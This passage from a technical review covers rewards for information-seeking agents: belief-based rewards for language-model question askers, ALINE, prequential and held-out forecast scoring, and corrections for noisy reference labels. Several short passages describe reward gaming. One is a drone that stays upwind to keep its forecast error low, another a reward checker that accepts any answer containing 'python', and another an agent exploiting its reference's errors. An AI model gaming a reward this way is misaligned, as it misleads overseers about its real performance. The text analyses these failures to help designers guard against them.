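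Training worked best with the falls removed, because large negative values otherwise overwhelmed the outcome reward and made training unstable. A weight of 0.1 worked, but training collapsed at 0.5 or above.

The table shows success rates on 433 new words for two sizes of the Qwen3 model. All versions first learned to imitate example games.

| Further training | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
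|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 13.3% |
| Outcome reward without the belief term | 16.5% | 24.4% |
| Outcome reward with the belief term | 24.8% | 33.7% |

DeepSeek-V3.2, a model with about 670 billion parameters that was not trained on this task, found 14.4% of the words. The models trained with the belief term also did better than those trained without it on tasks they had not practised, such as solving a murder mystery and diagnosing a fault in a customer's device. Auzina and colleagues provide clearer evidence for rewarding information at every turn than Hartmann and colleagues do, because the models in the last two rows differ mainly in how rewards were assigned to individual turns.

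Hartmann and colleagues argue that expected information gain is a better signal, because a change in the probability of one word may not reflect real information. Nobody has tested the two rewards on the same models and words. Auzina and colleagues' method requires the right answer for each training game but no list of wrong ones. Kriz and colleagues' method can score a question without the right answer, but it requires a set of plausible answers and a judge that can determine how each would affect the reply. Auzina and colleagues also point out that when a task has several good answers, rewarding belief in a single one could make the model's answers less varied.

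### Smaller networks that learn to ask and infer together

Language models bring general knowledge to the task, but when a simulator can generate the cases, a much smaller network can learn to choose measurements and interpret them.

*ALINE* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) trains a single network to output both an approximate belief about the unknown quantities and a policy for choosing the next measurement. The belief output learns from the log score of the true values, which the simulator supplies. The policy's reward is the improvement in that log score after each measurement. The paper describes this reward as self-estimated information gain, but it is also truth-based, because computing it requires the simulated true values, θ*.

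The total reward is on average a lower bound on the information gain, as in the log-score version of Rossa and colleagues' method, so with inaccurate beliefs it tends to understate how informative the measurements are. The network first learns to form beliefs from randomly chosen measurements so that the policy gets a useful reward from the start.

On a standard test in which an agent must locate hidden sources, ALINE gained at least 8.9 nats of information, compared with at least 7.7 for an earlier reinforcement learning method and at least 5.2 for random measurements. On an economic model, ALINE and the earlier method performed about equally well.

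ALINE also lets the user choose the target quantity after training. In one example, the network picks stimuli to test a person's perception. If the target is the person's sensitivity, it picks stimuli near the threshold of perception. To estimate how often the person guesses or loses concentration, it picks very weak or very strong stimuli, where errors have little to do with sensitivity.

In-context pure exploration adds a decision about when to stop. The agent has to give an answer within a set tolerance of the truth, with a set probability, using as few measurements as possible. The original method, from *In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration* (2025), chooses from a finite list of answers. *In-Context Pure Exploration in Continuous Decision Spaces* (Russo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) extends it to continuous quantities.

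One of their networks learns a normal distribution over the answer, using the log score of the true value. The reward for stopping is the share of random draws from that distribution that fall within the tolerance of the true value. The true value is therefore needed in training, but not afterwards. Like the linear score, the stopping reward would encourage exaggeration if it trained the distribution, but it trains only the choice of measurements and the decision to stop. Each measurement carries a penalty, which the program lowers when too many answers are wrong and raises when more are right than necessary.

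In one test, the agent had to find the highest copper concentration in an area from a few soil samples. Russo and colleagues fitted a smooth surface to survey data for each of many U.S. regions, trained the agent on some regions and tested it on others. The agent reached the target of 90% correct answers, while standard search methods did not, even with more samples.

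## Scoring predictions of things that can be observed

A drone over a real leak never learns the emission rate, but it does get sensor readings. A designer can have the drone predict some of these readings and grade the predictions with a proper score. This reward does not require θ*, and unlike entropy and KL divergence, it compares the agent's belief with something outside the agent.

### Holding back some readings

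The procedure has four steps:

1. Before the flight, the designer sets aside some test measurements, such as readings from a second sensor at fixed points.
2. The agent takes its own measurements and updates its belief without seeing the test readings.
3. The agent turns its final belief into a forecast of each test reading.
4. The program scores these forecasts against the actual readings, using the negative CRPS or the log score as the reward.

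The forecast in the third step averages the measurement model over the belief:

p(y | b_T, x) = ∫ p(y | θ, x) b_T(θ) dθ

Here x describes the test measurement, for example its position. With a particle filter, the program draws candidates according to their weights, computes the reading each one predicts, and adds simulated sensor noise. Without the noise, the forecasts would be too narrow. The CRPS is now in the units of the reading, such as parts per million of gas, instead of kilograms per hour.

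The agent in the earlier example looks for a leak along a pipe. It uses either an undamaged sensor with 5 metres of noise or a damaged one with 15 metres of noise, which it believes has only 1 metre. Suppose the designer holds back one reading from a third sensor, whose 5 metres of noise the agent models correctly.

| Agent's own reading | Entropy reduction (nats) | Expected CRPS, leak position (m) | Expected CRPS, held-back reading (m) | Expected log score, held-back reading |
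|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5.64 | 6.31 | −3.83 |
| Honest sensor | 0.80 | 2.52 | 3.78 | −3.32 |
| Damaged sensor | 2.31 | 11.3 | 10.3 | −7.27 |

Both scores of the held-back reading rank the damaged sensor last, as does the CRPS of the true position. After using the damaged sensor, the agent expects its forecast to be off by about 5 metres, but the typical error is about 16 metres.

### Forecasting every reading before using it

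Test readings use battery life, and the agent learns nothing from them. In *Present Position and Potential Developments*, Dawid (1984) avoids this waste with an approach he called prequential, short for "predictive sequential". The agent forecasts each reading just before it arrives, gets a score, and then uses the reading to update its belief. *Prequential Analysis* compares this with cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back a different part of the data. Neither method uses a reading to forecast itself, but in cross-validation two readings can each help to predict the other, which makes the forecasts look more accurate than they are.

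Dawid and Vovk (1999), in *Prequential probability*, state the weak prequential principle, which says that a judgement of a forecaster should depend only on the forecasts it issued and the outcomes that followed, not on its method or the forecasts it would have issued in other circumstances. An agent therefore gets no credit for a sophisticated model or a narrow belief if its forecasts fail.

In one of their tests, an imaginary gambler starts with £1 and bets against each forecast at odds the forecaster considers fair. If the forecasts are good, the gambler should not be able to win without limit. Suppose a drone keeps giving a 95% chance to an alarm that sounds only 60% of the time. A gambler who knows the real rate puts 60% of the money on the alarm and 40% on silence. The money shrinks to 0.63 times its value whenever the alarm sounds and grows eightfold whenever it doesn't. It typically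 grows by a factor of 1.74 per forecast, or about 260 after ten forecasts. The logarithm of the growth factor per forecast is 0.56 nats, which is also how much the drone's overconfidence worsens its log score per forecast, on average.

### When two answers predict the same readings

An agent can forecast readings well without knowing θ. If the gas concentration is again proportional to the leak rate divided by the wind speed, a leak of 2 kilograms per hour in a wind of 2 metres per second produces the same readings as a leak of 4 in a wind of 4.

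Suppose the second pair is the true one. The gas sensor has a noise of 10 parts per million (ppm), and the designer can also hold back a wind reading with a noise of 0.5 metres per second.

| Agent's belief about the leak | CRPS, leak rate (kg/h) | Expected CRPS, gas reading (ppm) | Expected CRPS, wind reading (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain of 4 kg/h (right) | 0 | 5.6 | 0.28 |
| Both equally likely | 0.5 | 5.6 | 0.64 |
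| Certain of 2 kg/h (wrong) | 2 | 5.6 | 1.72 |

The gas score is the same for all three beliefs, however many gas readings the designer holds back, but the wind score differs between them. The test measurements must therefore include some whose results differ between the answers the agent might confuse.

A fault that affects both the agent's sensor and the test sensor is equally hard to detect. If both place the leak 10 metres too far along the pipe, the agent can predict every test reading correctly, but its estimate will still be 10 metres off.

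### Noisy tests and easy tests

Sensor noise limits how good a forecast can be. In the pipe example, an agent that knew the exact position of the leak would still have an expected CRPS of 2.82 metres on the held-back reading. If the test sensor's noise were 50 metres instead of 5, the expected CRPS would be 28.3 metres after an honest reading and 28.8 after no reading at all. The score would vary by about 20 metres from flight to flight, so one average would need about 2,000 flights for its standard error to fall to the size of this difference.

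A prequential reward has a more serious problem, because the agent chooses which readings it has to predict. Upwind of a leak, a drone's readings are easy to predict because they contain only background gas and sensor noise. If the noise is 10 ppm, the drone's expected CRPS there is 5.6 ppm. Inside the plume, if uncertainty about the leak adds an independent 30 ppm to the spread of its forecast, its expected CRPS is 17.8 ppm. A drone rewarded for a low CRPS on its next reading therefore stays upwind and learns nothing. The prequential principle does not prevent this, because it covers how to grade forecasts, not which events to forecast. The designer should therefore choose the test points, before the flight or at random.

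Prequential scores are safer for improving the agent's model than for rewarding its choice of measurements. *Generalized Bayesian deep reinforcement learning* (Sinha Roy, Everitt and colleagues, 2024) uses them to improve the model. Its agent keeps many candidate models of an unknown environment. After each episode, the agent multiplies each model's weight by exp(−S), where S is the total penalty for the model's predictions of what happened. This works even for neural networks that can generate possible outcomes but cannot compute their probabilities. The agent then uses the weighted models to plan for a separate reward.

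Sometimes the outcome is never observed, for example because a battery fails before the test reading. Raghu and colleagues examine this problem for language-model agents that run out of steps before they finish a task. The exact solution is to average the score over success and failure, weighted by the true chance of success from the point where the agent stopped, but that chance is usually unknown. A simpler approach is to count every unfinished task as a failure, but this lowers the best-scoring forecast. If 60% of tasks would eventually succeed, but a third of those would need more steps than the limit allows, the best-scoring forecast is 40%.

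### A prediction reward beside a KL reward

Villarreal and colleagues compared a prediction reward with a KL reward in simulated tests of materials. Their prediction reward was the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency index. After each experiment, the program uses the estimated properties to predict the stresses in a separate test that the agent did not choose. The index is

1 − (total error of the predictions) / (total error of always predicting the average stress)

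This reward is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the average. It does not require θ*, because a laboratory could measure the test stresses without knowing the true properties. However, it scores only the agent's best estimates, not their uncertainty, so it cannot penalise overconfidence as the CRPS does.

The agent had to estimate a material's yield stress, which is the stress at which it starts to deform permanently, and how quickly it hardens afterwards. The agent chose six steps, each increasing or decreasing the strain in one of two directions, so there were 4,096 possible experiments. After 200 simulated experiments with each reward, both rewards had led the agent to choose the same experiment, with six increases in the same direction. The estimates were 0.303 for a true yield stress of 0.3 and 0.958 for a true hardening value of 1.

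This material behaves the same in every direction, and larger strains reveal more about hardening, so the same experiment was best for both rewards. Similarly, one grid cell was best for all three carbon dioxide drones.

The straight-line approximation in Villarreal and colleagues' Kalman filter can make the belief too narrow and inflate the KL reward, so for a harder problem they gave the agent the average of the KL and prediction rewards. The problem involved a material whose strength depends on direction, with six unknown properties and 248,832 possible experiments. The agent chose to stretch the sample four times along one axis and shear it once. In one version of the task, its estimates of all six properties were within 6% of the truth. They did not train an agent on either reward alone for this material, so the results do not show whether the prediction reward prevented any errors.

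### Correcting for a noisy reference

Sometimes a designer has an imperfect measurement of θ itself, such as a label from a cheap detector. Ferro (2017) points out in *Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error* that a proper score then favours good forecasts of the observation over good forecasts of the truth. If the designer knows how often the measurement is wrong, a corrected score can remove this bias on average.

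#### Yes-or-no references

Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, give a correction for questions with two answers. Suppose a detector labels leaks as large or small. It calls a fraction e₀ of small leaks large and a fraction e₁ of large leaks small. If S(large) and S(small) are the scores that a forecast would get under each answer, the corrected scores are

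- label "large": [(1 − e₀) S(large) − e₁ S(small)] / (1 − e₀ − e₁)
- label "small": [(1 − e₁) S(small) − e₀ S(large)] / (1 − e₀ − e₁)

For example, a detector might have e₀ = 0.1 and e₁ = 0.3, and a drone might give an 80% chance of a large leak. The drone's Brier penalty should be 0.04 if the leak is large and 0.64 if it is small. The formulas give −0.26 for the label "large" and 0.74 for the label "small". If the leak is large, the detector labels it "large" 70% of the time, so the average penalty is 0.7 × (−0.26) + 0.3 × 0.74 = 0.04. If the leak is small, the average is 0.64, so both averages match the intended penalties.

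When 80% of leaks are large, the detector labels 58% of all leaks large, so a forecast of 58% would get the best average Brier score without the correction. The correction makes scores vary more because it widens the gap between the two possible penalties from 0.6 to 1. In this example, the designer needs about four times as many flights to estimate the average score as precisely as with error-free labels. As e₀ + e₁ approaches 1, the variance grows without limit, and at exactly 1 the label contains no information.

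The correction requires known error rates that depend only on the true answer. If the same gust of wind causes errors in both the drone and the detector, those errors are related and the corrected score is wrong even on average. *Replication Markets* (2020), which applies surrogate scores to forecasts about scientific claims, describes finding a reference with known error rates as the remaining challenge.

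Liu and Chen show that a designer can sometimes estimate these rates from how often several references agree. Suppose 40% of leaks are large and three independent detectors have the error rates above. Each detector classifies 34% of leaks as large, both detectors in a given pair label the same leak large 20.2% of the time, and all three do so 13.8% of the time. These three percentages let the designer recover the error rates and the share of large leaks, provided the designer knows whether most leaks are large or small. Without that knowledge, the designer cannot distinguish these detectors from ones that swap the two labels.

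An agent that can cause errors in its reference breaks the assumption too. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automatic reward checking, mostly in training language models. If the errors are random, the learning signal is multiplied by 1 − e₀ − e₁, which is also the denominator in Liu and Chen's formulas. Such errors mostly slow learning. In one study, reversing the rewards for 40% of the questions lowered a model's score on a mathematics test from 75.9% to 72.0%. In another, the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", and accuracy was 0.6% instead of 85.6%. A drone that chooses where to fly could similarly learn to visit places where the reference errs in its favour.

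#### References with a numerical error

For numbers, Ferro's approach is to construct a score whose average over the reference's errors equals the score against the truth. Bessac and Naveau (2021), in *Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations*, give the formula for the log score of a normal belief with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If the reference y equals the truth plus normal noise with standard deviation ω, the corrected penalty is

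ln σ + [(y − μ)² − ω²] / (2σ²) + ½ ln 2π

Subtracting ω² removes the part of the squared error that comes from the reference. Suppose a drone's estimates have a typical error of 0.5 kilograms per hour and the reference has a typical error of 1. The drone would get its best ordinary log score by reporting a standard deviation of 1.12, but its best corrected score by reporting 0.5.

This holds only on average over many cases. If a single reference lies within ω of the estimate, the term in square brackets is negative, so the penalty falls without limit as σ shrinks. A network trained on a few such cases could learn to output a σ near zero. The corrected score is also very noisy when σ is small. With ω = 1 and σ = 0.1, the reference's error alone gives the score a standard deviation of about 71 nats.

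Bessac and Naveau propose a more stable alternative, which averages the ordinary score over the possible true values, given the reference. This also works for the CRPS, but the designer must know how the true values are distributed as well as how large the reference's errors are. They tested it on a month of hourly wind speeds from a weather station in Wisconsin. A forecast's average CRPS was 0.82 against the raw observations and 0.73 after the correction, which matched the value their fitted model gave for the true wind. The score's standard deviation fell from 0.67 to 0.48.

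The distribution of true values has to come from outside the agent. If the designer used the agent's own belief instead and the reference were very noisy, the corrected score would nearly equal the belief's generalised entropy, and overconfidence would again raise the reward.

### From simulated truth to the field

A designer can combine the two kinds of reward by training the agent first with the CRPS in a simulator, then with a label-free reward on real measurements. The second stage could adapt the policy to conditions that the simulator lacks.

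Many methods stop after the first stage. *JADAI* (2025) trains a measurement policy and a belief network together in simulation, then freezes both before the first real measurement. Villarreal and colleagues suggest retraining their policy with a limited number of real tests, but did not try it.

*Step-DAD* (Hedman, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) comes closer. The agent starts the real experiment with a policy it learned in simulation. Partway through, the program updates the belief with the readings so far and uses it as the prior for another round of simulated training on only the remaining steps. Each simulated run draws a value of θ from the belief, treats it as the truth, and rewards measurements that distinguish it from other draws. This tuning maximises a lower bound on the expected information gain without needing θ*. The tuned policies chose better measurements than fixed policies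 and coped better with data unlike the original simulations.

The real readings affect this tuning only through the belief. Hedman and colleagues warn that a policy trained in simulation relies on the model both to generate its practice data and to measure how much it has learned. Tuning makes the practice data more realistic, but the same model still measures the information. An agent that trusted the damaged pipe sensor could therefore still prefer it after tuning.

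Nobody appears to have tested the full combination of training an agent on simulations where the truth is known, then continuing reinforcement learning on real readings with a label-free reward. Holding back some of the real readings would make such a test safer, because the designer could stop tuning if the information reward rose while forecasts of those readings got worse. That pattern would probably mean the agent was becoming more confident without becoming more accurate.
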